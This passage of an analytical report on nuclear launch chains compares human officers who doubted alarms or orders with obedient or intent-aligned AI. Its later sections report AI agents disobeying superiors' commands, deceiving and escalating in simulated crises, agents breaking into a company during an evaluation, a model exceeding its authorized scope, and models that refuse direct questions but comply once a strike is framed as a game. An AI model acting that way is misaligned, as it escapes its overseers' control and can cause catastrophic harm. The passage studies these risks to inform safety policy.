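The duty to refuse therefore offers some protection against reckless authorized use, mainly when there is time to argue and the order is plainly illegal. It offers almost none against mistaken use, because an order to respond to a false alarm looks like lawful self-defense. Kehler said he could imagine asking for a pause even when time was short, but he gave no example of what would prompt him to.

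### Officers who doubted an alarm or a launch

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center on September 26, 1983, when satellites reported five American Minuteman missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. He correctly decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight and clouds as launches. His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

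Petrov recalled telephoning his superiors to report a malfunction, though in some versions of the story he does nothing. If his recollection is right, he disobeyed less than the legend suggests, because passing on a judgment is part of a warning officer's job.

There is good evidence for the false alarm and for Petrov's part in it, including the recollections of a Soviet general once responsible for the warning system. The claim that Petrov prevented a war is weaker, because it assumes that his superiors would have believed the alarm and that the leadership would have fired. The Soviet system normally required radar to confirm satellite warnings, and the radars would have found nothing. Still, the alarm came in one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and Petrov spared the leadership a choice that could have led to a mistaken launch. He doubted a warning and never received a launch order,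 so an obedient AI in the missile silos would have changed nothing that night, though an AI at his own desk might have changed a great deal.

Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of a Soviet submarine brigade, was aboard the submarine B-59 near Cuba on October 27, 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force the submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and out of contact with Moscow. Savitsky thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. After talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, he calmed down and surfaced.

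This account depends heavily on Orlov's memory, and other officers from the same group of submarines have doubted that Savitsky ever gave such an order. The popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone said no, goes further than Orlov did. The submarine was fairly clearly under great strain with a nuclear weapon on board, but how close its crew came to using the weapon is much less certain.

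Moscow had not ordered B-59 to fire, so firing the torpedo would have been unauthorized, even though Savitsky would have acted on a false belief rather than out of disloyalty. Arkhipov at most talked a colleague out of firing without an order; he did not refuse one from his country's leader. An obedient AI in Savitsky's place would not have fired without an order, so the episode supports obedience as much as human judgment. However, some veterans recalled oral instructions that let captains use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull. If those instructions existed, the AI's restraint would have depended on how well it could tell a warning charge from an attack.

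The Okinawa story, also from the missile crisis, would be the best example of a crew stopping a launch. John Bordne, a former US Air Force missile technician, made it widely known in 2015. He said that in the early hours of October 28, 1962, his launch crew on the island received a coded order to fire four nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes matched. In his account, Captain William Bassett hesitated because US forces were one alert level below the one at which he expected a launch order, and because three of the four targets were outside the Soviet Union. Another officer wanted to go ahead, so Bassett sent armed men to stop him. Bassett then asked headquarters to confirm the order, and headquarters told the crews to stand down.

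Bassett died before the story came out, and no publicly known document confirms it. Other veterans of the missile units on Okinawa insisted that it never happened. Bordne may be telling the truth, since the Air Force had good reason to keep such an error quiet, but there is too little evidence for his account to draw much from it.

If he is right, President Kennedy had not ordered the strike, and the launch would have been unauthorized even though the codes were valid. A machine that checked only the codes would have launched. Bassett noticed that the order did not fit the situation, which none of the formal checks required him to do. An AI might do the same if its designers gave it the alert level and the target list and let it act on a mismatch, but it would then be doing more than following orders.

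### Doubts about the president himself

Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. He appealed, and the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. It later discharged him for failing to show the qualities of leadership it expected.

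Hering worried about reckless authorized use, and he had found the gap that Kehler described to the senators more than four decades later. A crew has to trust that someone higher up has judged whether an order makes sense, but the person at the top is the president, whom nobody is authorized to check. Hering had not refused an order, but the Air Force discharged him. It was willing to lose an experienced officer, a veteran of rescue missions in Vietnam, rather than have a man at the launch keys who wanted to judge the president's state of mind.

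In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal ended Richard Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one. The press reported this within weeks, and Schlesinger spoke about it in later years. No written instruction is publicly known, and accounts differ on exactly what he said and to whom.

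Nixon gave no such order, but if he had, Schlesinger's instruction would have had little basis in law. The secretary of defense is in the chain of command but has no power to veto the president, and the secretary of state is not in the chain. A commander who followed the instruction would have delayed a valid order on the word of someone not entitled to stop it. Many people would be glad of that delay, though they might feel differently if the order had been a response to a real attack.

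On January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd of President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then gathered the officers responsible for the Pentagon's command center and went over the launch procedures with them. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he told the officers to do nothing without involving him.

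The meeting again reflected a worry about reckless authorized use. Milley confirmed under oath that September that it had taken place, but he disputed what it meant. He testified that he had wanted to refresh everyone's memory of the procedures, that the president alone could order a launch, and that he had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. He was reminding his officers of a rule if the procedures already called for consulting the chairman, but claiming a power his office does not have if he meant that a launch had to wait for him. No order came, so the officers never had to find out which it was.

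None of these six cases shows anyone refusing a leader's deliberate nuclear order. The closest case is a secondhand story from April 1969, after North Korea shot down an American spy plane. George Carver, a former CIA official, reportedly said that Nixon had been drinking and ordered a nuclear strike, and that Kissinger and the Joint Chiefs agreed to do nothing until he was sober. Even in this account, the military delayed the order rather than refusing it. The only nuclear attacks ever carried out, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, went ahead as planned.

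The lack of refusals does not show that officers would obey, because leaders have hardly ever given them the chance to refuse, and a president who expects resistance may never give the order. McKeon told the committee about a senior commander who, in a non-nuclear matter, foresaw an order he thought might be illegal and began questioning Pentagon lawyers months ahead. This kind of quiet resistance may leave no public record.

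### What service members say they would do

Researchers can use surveys to ask people how they would respond to an order they have never received. Carpenter and Santoso polled 818 active-duty US troops in June 2025. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". Yet among the troops who were asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey.

Among other troops, who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56% said they would drop the bomb. A few minutes of thinking about the law had apparently lowered compliance by 13 points. Carpenter and Santoso also found that willingness to disobey an order to shoot civilians rose by eight points when they reminded troops that shooting civilians violates international law. They call the results preliminary, but the results suggest that many service members know the duty in general and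 don't think of it when they hear a particular order.

A second survey from the same research group gave a lower figure. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* (2025) describes a survey that asked 750 veterans and active-duty personnel to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Of these, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse, and 14% chose "other". Some of those who chose "other" said it would depend, for example, on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first or on whether they trusted the president's motives.

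Two things may help explain the large difference between 69% and 44%. Veterans no longer face a court-martial, and the option of answering "other" gave uneasy respondents an alternative to saying yes. Both surveys also overlapped with the Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and support for the president's sole authority fell by ten points over the two weeks of the second survey. Opinions that change this much with the wording and the news are a poor guide to what a crew would do in a crisis.

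Carpenter makes a similar point in a column about troops facing orders to act against their fellow Americans. Whether they would actually disobey is "a murkier question", she wrote in a passage quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Some of those who told the researchers they would resist were thinking of indirect methods, such as asking questions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". These might work for one member of a large unit with a day's notice, but they would help less in a launch center, where the crew has only minutes.

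The scenario also differs from a missile officer's job in a way that probably matters more, because the respondents knew that the target was a city full of civilians. Kehler's account suggests that a launch crew would not know enough to judge its target, so it would never face the question in that form. A bomber crew might. Both surveys described an order that looks wrong on its face, so they are evidence about reckless use. A survey about mistaken use would need a different question, such as whether an officer would launch on a valid order if he suspected that the warning behind it was false.

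Carpenter and Santoso also cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied cases in which troops disobeyed illegal orders. She found that troops find it easier to refuse when others do, and that open refusal works best. Missile crews are poorly placed to influence one another this way, because each crew sits in its own bunker and cannot easily see what the others decide.

### Whether disobedience has prevented war

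In "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Benedictine College political scientist Nathan Orlando argues for leaving launch decisions to fallible humans. By "user error" he means departures from procedure that turned out to save lives. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, summarizes his reasoning at length. Classical strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling held that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reconsider. Orlando links all three to people. In his view, doubt, fear and caution look like weaknesses in an operator but have kept deterrence stable, because they make people hesitate before doing something irreversible. He argues that an AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations and doesn't understand cause and effect well enough to recognize its own errors. He would use AI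 for intelligence and analysis but keep it away from launch decisions.

Petrov is one of his main examples. Another is the alarm of October 5, 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway, and the error was discovered before anyone told the president.

By Orlando's account, Petrov departed from procedure, whereas the staff in 1960 seem to have done their job by checking an alarm before passing it on. The 1960 case is therefore a reason to keep people in the warning system, but not a reason to favor disobedience. Feaver drew this more modest conclusion when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in the known close calls a human assessment had found the attack unreal, and that people therefore need as much time as possible to make one. Giving them that time is becoming harder. Orlando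 estimates that the newest weapons leave as little as three minutes for a decision, which is very little time for a person to notice that something is wrong.

Breaking procedure can also make things worse. If Orlov's account is accurate, Savitsky broke procedure when he called for the torpedo, and Arkhipov held him to the rules. The Minuteman crews who slept on duty also broke the rules. Stories in which someone broke a rule and no disaster followed cannot show whether breaking rules helps on average.

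The stories are also selected by their outcome. If an officer in 1983 had trusted the satellites and a war had followed, few people would be left to study it, so the surviving record contains only nights that ended well. Sagan called a related problem "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that Ford takes up. A false alarm that causes no launch may show that the safeguards work, or that everyone has been lucky so far. Ford notes that defenders of current nuclear postures tend to be comfortable with the risks, while critics and disarmament advocates tend to credit luck. The cases don't settle which explanation is right. Petrov's case shows that human doubt can catch an error, but we can't learn from these cases how often it would.

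Training, however, discourages doubt. Launch officers rehearse the procedure until it is routine, and Hering, a trainee who wanted to think about it, was discharged. The officers who remain may be less inclined to doubt than the troops in Carpenter's surveys. Feaver was unsure what they would do. In his written testimony, he listed among the things that would matter most whether the people who push the buttons would do so, given what is now known about nuclear war. If he is right to be unsure, neither an enemy nor anyone hoping for a refusal can count on one.

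The remaining objection is that doubt could also stop a proper order. Senator Rubio warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against "bunker lawyers" who disobey whatever they disagree with. Kehler feared that conflicting signals from Congress could leave the forces confused or paralyzed at a critical moment. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so nobody has had the opportunity to block a justified one. The record therefore makes doubters look better than it should. Orlando acknowledges that Petrov risked his country's ability to retaliate on an educated guess. If the five missiles had been real and more had followed, the same guess would have lost the Soviet Union time to respond.

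The harm from such an error depends on which weapons survive the attack. Senator Merkley reminded the witnesses that the United States keeps submarines and bombers partly so that it doesn't have to decide within a couple of minutes. If an officer wrongly dismisses a real attack, a country with submarines at sea may lose its silos but can still retaliate. It has less protection against doubt on the submarines themselves, because a crew that refuses a proper order after the silos are destroyed may control the country's last nuclear weapons.

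## What perfect obedience removes and what it adds

If machines held every post between the leader and the weapons, obeyed perfectly and never broke down, the consequences would differ for unauthorized, mistaken and reckless launches. No existing system comes close to this, but the assumption lets us examine what would happen if AI agents followed their orders separately from whether they would.

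### Launches nobody ordered

An obedient AI would never fire on its own initiative or conspire with a neighboring crew, so it would eliminate unauthorized use by the agents themselves.

Some human errors would disappear too. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that a Minuteman crew could switch war plans by entering one wrong digit, and destroy Moscow instead of remote missiles in Siberia. He also reports that US Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise.

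The remaining risk comes from anyone else who can send a valid order. The military holds the codes that make a launch order valid, and it distributed them widely during the Cold War. Blair reports that nobody recalled them when the Clinton administration rolled back predelegation around 1993. Launch officers like him could not tell which of the people with access had sent an order, and an obedient AI could not tell either.

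If machines also replaced those code holders, the risk would shift to the people who build and maintain the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that someone could seize an automated military through backdoors, cyberattack or instructions planted by insiders. Someone who corrupted a shared AI system might control every launcher that runs it, which is more than a disloyal officer could subvert from his own post.

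### Orders based on a mistake

An intent-aligned AI might refuse to retaliate for an attack that never happened. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when such an agent does better than an obedient one. In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot must infer it from her orders. She sometimes errs, giving each possible order with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how well the order serves her aims and β is how erratic she is. When β is close to zero she almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large she picks almost at random.

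Milli and colleagues then compare the value of what the robot does with the value of following her literal order. A blindly obedient robot can never improve on the order. A robot that makes the best possible inference about her aims, using an accurate model of her, does at least as well on average, and does better unless she is perfectly rational and so makes no mistakes.

This result only partly applies to a launch order. The robot learns from a long series of orders, whereas a launch order comes once, if ever. Milli and colleagues prove that one version of their robot obeys the first order if some possible set of aims would make that order the best choice. An order to fire at a country that has not attacked meets this condition, because it would be the best choice for a leader who wanted a first strike. To recognize the order as a mistake, the AI would have to know from some other source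 that this leader does not want a first strike.

The person in the model also knows the state of the world and merely chooses badly. A leader misled by a false alarm may choose sensibly given what he believes, so an AI can correct him only if it has evidence that he lacks. If it receives the same satellite data, it may well be misled too. Extra sensors would help, but they would also give an enemy another target, and someone who could feed the AI false signs of calm might stop a proper launch.

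An AI that can refuse orders may also do so because it misunderstands what the leader wants. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeyed too often when its model of a person left out something the person cared about, and that it could then do worse than a blindly obedient robot. An AI that understood casualties but not alliance commitments might refuse an order that the leader had good reason to give. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

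An AI that doubted a launch order could ask for confirmation before refusing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that a robot that allows for human error has a reason to ask for confirmation, while one that ignores human error sees none. Human crews already do something similar. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) writes that submarines would surface to confirm a launch order if it arrived without an earlier rise in alert. Asking only for confirmation would catch a slip, such as choosing the wrong war plan. But a leader who still believed a false alarm would confirm the order, unless the AI also told him why it doubted the warning.

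There is little time for such an exchange. On Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack, the president decides about 17 minutes after the enemy launch, the order goes out by minute 20, and the first warheads land around minute 27. If the AI asked and heard nothing back, it would need a default, and choosing one would bring back the always/never dilemma. An AI that launched by default could carry out a mistaken order, while one that held its fire would let an enemy stop a proper launch by cutting the link.

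Plain obedience might also reduce mistaken orders by saving time. On the same timeline, staff and crews need about four minutes to format the order, send it, authenticate it and ready the missiles, while the president has roughly six to decide. If machines did that work in seconds, he could think for several minutes longer without losing the missiles. But the military, which Blair says has long pushed presidents toward launching before the first warhead lands, might prefer to keep that time as a safety margin.

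### Orders the leader means

If the leader knows the facts and consistently wants the strike, both kinds of AI launch, so intent alignment offers no protection. The outcome is less clear if he is drunk or in a rage, because an AI that served his settled wishes might wait until he was sober or calm. Its designers would then have to decide which state of mind counted as his intent.

Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that a decision to use nuclear weapons should be "legitimate, rational, and well informed" as well as authorized. Davis, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, observes that most of the effort on US nuclear command has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Obedient AI would continue that effort without improving the qualities he thinks it neglects.

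An AI would need a standard of its own to stop a reckless order. Anthropic has given its AI model Claude such a standard for a different danger. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage instructing Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". A similar rule for launch orders would give the AI a veto over the legitimate leader. Whoever wrote the rule would share that veto, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that only the legitimate authority should decide.

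### A model of the trade

Obedience therefore removes one danger but also a protection against others. A simple model shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. It measures losses in wrongful launches per year and at first includes only unauthorized and reckless launches. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate real risks.

- u is the rate of unauthorized launches by people in the chain.
- p is the rate of reckless orders, and D is the share of them that people stop.
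- j is the rate of proper orders, and F is the share of them that people wrongly refuse.
- w is the cost of one such refusal, relative to the cost of one wrongful launch.
- q is the rate of reckless orders once the leader knows that the machines will obey him.

With people in the chain, the yearly loss is

u + p(1 − D) + wjF

With obedient AI, every reckless order goes through and nothing else goes wrong, so the loss is q.

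Suppose the leader behaves the same either way (q = p) and people never refuse a proper order (F = 0). Obedient AI is then safer only if pD is smaller than u, meaning that people stop fewer launches than they start. If u is 1 in 100,000 a year and D is 0.3, p must be below about 1 in 30,000 a year, or about 1 in 300 per century. Anyone who thinks a reckless order is more likely than that should, on these numbers, prefer people to obedient AI.

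The comparison changes if obedience makes leaders bolder. The table gives losses per 100,000 years, with u and D as before and F still at zero.

| Reckless orders per year (p) | People | Obedient AI, q = p | Obedient AI, q = 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71 | 100 | 200 |

With a very careful leader (the top row), obedient AI is safer as long as he stays that careful. If he gives reckless orders twice as often once he knows the machines will obey (q = 2p), relying on people is safer even in that row. Obedient AI is then safer only if p is below about 1 in 130,000.

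Counting the proper orders that people wrongly refuse strengthens the case for machines. Suppose a proper order comes once in 1,000 years, people refuse a tenth of such orders, and each refusal does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful launch (w = 0.1). This adds another 1 in 100,000 to the loss with people, and with q equal to p, the break-even point moves from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 15,000. The 0.1 for w is open to dispute. Someone who thinks retaliation protects nobody once deterrence has failed would set it near zero, while someone who expects the enemy to keep attacking until it meets a response might set it above one.

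The same calculation applies to mistaken orders. If a false alarm leads to a launch order once in 10,000 years and people stop a tenth of those orders, replacing those people with obedient AI adds a further 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of a wrongful launch. That increase alone cancels the reduction in risk from ending unauthorized use. An intent-aligned AI that stopped three in ten of the mistaken orders would do better than people, provided it did not also block too many proper ones.

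The model overstates the benefit of obedient AI by removing all of u. If half of all unauthorized launches would come from outsiders or code holders whom the machines cannot tell from the leader, the gain is half as large. The break-even point for reckless orders, with F reset to zero, then falls to 1 in 60,000.

### What leaders order when they expect obedience

Much depends on q, and there are reasons to think it would be higher than p. A leader who expects his officers to object has to prepare an explanation, and if they refuse, he may lose face and possibly his office. He may therefore decide not to give the order. With obedient machines, he would not have to explain himself or risk a refusal.

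Predictability also makes a leader more capable. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives this as an advantage of robots that commit themselves in advance, since people plan better when they know how a machine will respond to a command. This helps a leader with reckless aims as much as one with sound aims.

Obedient AI could also make a leader more cautious. In the secondhand story about Nixon in 1969, his subordinates agreed to do nothing until he was sober. A leader who knows that people filter what he says can rant safely, while one whose words are carried out directly might choose them more carefully. But leaving aside u and F, obedient AI does better only if q is below p(1 − D). The leader must therefore cut his own reckless orders by more than the share that people would have stopped, which is 30% if D is 0.3.

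Anticipated refusal also makes D a poor measure of what people contribute. Suppose the prospect of refusal deters leaders from giving half of the reckless orders they feel an urge to give, and people stop 30% of the orders that are given. People then prevent 65% of the reckless launches that would otherwise happen. Only 15 of those 65 percentage points come from open refusal, while the other 50 come from orders that leaders never give, which leave no trace.

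If leaders have rarely felt the urge, however, people have prevented very little. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by counting refusals.

### Why the layout of the chain matters

D describes the whole chain, and it can differ greatly from any one person's willingness to refuse. Suppose each person or crew refuses half the time, independently of the others. If an order must pass through three people in a row, 12.5% of orders get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the order goes to five crews at once and any two are enough to launch, 81% get through, because the launch fails only if all five refuse or exactly one complies, which happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely combinations.

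The Minuteman force resembles the five crews. Blair's squadron had 50 missiles and five launch capsules, his own and four backups. Wiese writes in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that a launch takes "votes" from two crews, and that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

This redundancy is meant to survive an attack, but it makes up for a crew that refuses in much the same way as for a crew that is dead. If each crew refused 30% of reckless orders, 97% of those orders would still get through, so D for that part of the chain would be 0.03. The model's break-even point would then move from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 3,000, which is much more favorable to obedient AI. If an order instead had to pass through three equally reluctant people in turn, only 34% of reckless orders would get through.

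Replacing launch crews with obedient machines would thus sacrifice little protection. A lot could be lost by replacing people who must each pass on the order before it can reach the crews, but the American chain has few of them, since the president's advisers have no veto and the Pentagon can send his order straight to the crews. The president may not even get his advisers' advice. Blair reports that in some exercises and real incidents in the decade before he wrote, none of the other advisers joined the emergency call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

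These calculations assume that people refuse independently. Real crews share the same training and receive the same message, so their refusals would tend to coincide. Copies of one AI model would be far more alike. Anthropic tells Claude that its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people may send it the same message. This also applies to copies in a chain that all receive the same order and evidence. If they would all refuse the same half of such orders, 50% get through whether there are three copies in a row or five side by side. Extra copies would add no independent check, and a single flaw could make every launcher refuse a proper order at once.

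### Doubt has to fall on the right orders

People's judgment adds something only if they refuse bad orders more often than good ones. In the model, where refusals prevent a loss of pD and cause a loss of wjF, this means D must be larger than F. If people refuse good and bad orders equally often, they are merely unreliable. A country might still gain from that unreliability if most of its launch orders were reckless, but an equipment fault that blocked launches equally often would bring the same gain.

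It often has to be much larger, because proper orders may be more common than reckless ones. If a proper order came once in 1,000 years and a reckless one once in 10,000, and people stopped 30% of the reckless orders and 10% of the proper ones, about three out of four refusals would wrongly block a proper order. The refusals would still do more good than harm if a wrong refusal did a tenth as much harm as a wrongful launch. If it did the same amount of harm, the refusals would do more than three times as much harm as good, and obedience would be better.

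Launch crews have little of the information or time they need to tell the orders apart. In Blair's view, launching on warning turns people into "virtual automatons". Crews at the warning centers took eight minutes to cancel the two most frightening false alarms when the procedure allowed three, and they lost their jobs for it.

The Air Force also tries to remove doubt in advance. Wiese explains that personnel screening weeds out people who might launch without orders and those who would be "less likely to turn keys when ordered". At the end of their training, Blair and his classmates signed statements that they were willing to fire. Measures like these lower F, as intended, but they also lower D.

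In a launch on warning, then, the crews already behave much like obedient AI, and replacing them with machines would mainly remove the risk of crews acting on their own. People have more to contribute when a president wants to strike first, because there is time for the questions Feaver expected them to ask. Even in that case, Blair calls insubordination "a weak reed to lean on", because the military teaches obedience to civilians so deeply. He adds that if officers did refuse reliably, civilian control would suffer. That harm is real, but it counts for less in the model, where even rare refusals can matter if they fall mainly on reckless orders.

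### Rulers who need their soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader argument for keeping people who can refuse orders. It points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, which restrains a government in two ways. The government cannot harm its forces, or the population they come from, so badly that they overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and the forces can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints.

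MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to dictators, who depend on a coalition of supporters that can desert them. Machine police and soldiers, built to obey with total loyalty, would free a dictator from that dependence. *AI-enabled coups* adds that the need for other people's help spreads power through society, and that competing militaries could rush to adopt such systems.

The argument works best for tasks that need many people for a long time. Putting down an uprising takes thousands of soldiers who must keep obeying for days, often within sight of the people they are hurting. They can also see their comrades desert. A Minuteman launch needs only two crews and a few minutes, so a mutiny would have little time to spread. Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, an anti-nuclear group, said that stopping a president's launch order would take something like "a full scale mutiny" (Breaking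 Defense, 2017).

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run by AI to one that lives on oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Long before AI, nuclear weapons made leaders less dependent on people for military force by giving them enormous destructive power that a small staff can use. Thousands of people still keep the arsenal guarded and ready, but they have no say in a particular launch. Automating the launch crews would therefore remove only what little remained of the check that comes from needing human cooperation. That check was never very strong. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, societies that depended on human cooperation have still committed genocide, so rulers have found enough people willing to carry out tasks that were worse and took longer than turning a launch key.

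The argument applies better to a first strike that a leader prepares over days. The planners and commanders could object, stall, resign or warn others, and replacing them with machines would remove those chances.

A leader also depends on other people to stay in office. If he orders a reckless strike, or seems about to, his ministers may remove him and his soldiers may stop protecting him. This gives him a reason to hold back even if the launch crews would obey. If obedient AI systems ran the army, the police and the administration, he would have less to fear, and reckless orders could become more common even if human officers still turned the launch keys.

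## Whether AI agents stay within their orders

Nobody has publicly tested whether a system built to launch nuclear weapons would carry out every authenticated order and do nothing else. Researchers have instead put large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of simulated weapons. Most of these experiments test what a model chooses when it is free to decide. Only one of those described here also tested whether a model disobeys a superior's commands.

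### Agents that violate commands

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents in scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Developers train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the study's premise is that conflicts between these goals can lead to disaster. For example, an agent trying to be helpful by winning a war for its side may do terrible harm and then lie about it. The three-stage test looked for catastrophic actions, deception, and violations of instructions or a superior's commands. All of these occurred, although the setup did not deliberately induce misbehavior.

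The violations bear most directly on a launch chain. An agent with full authority over a weapon breaks no order by using it, however terrible the result, so a catastrophic action is weak evidence about obedience. But Xu and colleagues showed that their agents can also disobey a superior's command, and following commands is the one thing an obedient AI is supposed to do.

A state would also need to know that its launch agent would almost never disobey. Even if the agent obeyed in each of 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence).

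Xu and colleagues also found that stronger reasoning abilities often increased the risks they studied. Perhaps a model that reasons better is also better at finding arguments for a catastrophic action, including arguments for disregarding a command, but that explanation is a guess.

Developers have since replaced the models in this study. The later nuclear experiments described below used newer models but did not test obedience to a superior, so it is unclear whether current models would do better.

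Recent evidence from outside role-play is not reassuring. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

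These agents had open-ended tasks and many tools, whereas a launch agent would have one task and few ways to stray from it. OpenAI's testing also caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But a leading developer could not get its newest model to stay reliably within its limits, and half of the definition of an obedient AI is that it "does nothing it was not ordered to do."

### What models choose in a simulated crisis

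If an agent acts on its own judgment, the harm depends on what it tends to choose. Rivera and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, using wargames among invented nations. Most of their models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated longer crises between two nuclear superpowers, with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) playing the leaders. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. They moved simultaneously and picked from 30 options ranging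 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents and unauthorized acts.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Signaling covers alerts and posturing without using a weapon.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
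|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column rests on three events. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and Payne attributes both cases to the accident mechanism in his main text but writes in some footnotes that the model chose all-out war. The main text is probably right, because it names the lesser options that GPT-5.2 picked, and the model described one move as limited to military targets, which fits the lesser option better. Still, one of those options was an "expanded nuclear campaign", so GPT-5.2 was partly responsible for the escalation.

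GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in the nine games without one and lost all of them to the other models, but in the 12 games with a deadline it used the weapons every time and won three quarters. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. If the effect is real, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it safe, even though a real launch decision must be made within minutes.

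No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time. This shows that the models can state one intention and act on another when that helps them win. However, they were signaling to an enemy under rules that allowed bluffing, so the result does not show an agent deceiving its own commander.

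*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a simpler game. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one of them has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it destroys its rival and wins, and the rival cannot retaliate, so launching is always the best move under the rules. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine engaged with the same decision when it appeared as a move in an academic game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

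Both effects would be serious in a launch chain. A model that refuses a plain question about nuclear use might also refuse a plain order, which would violate the "always" requirement. If a model cooperates once someone calls the decision a game, it might launch for anyone who finds the right description, violating the "never" requirement. The language effect is even odder, because the crisis itself had not changed.

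### The same question asked five times

A single game cannot show whether a model would make the same choice again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight models each prompt five times. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation in a crisis and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and building nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. The models gave about 380,000 answers in total.

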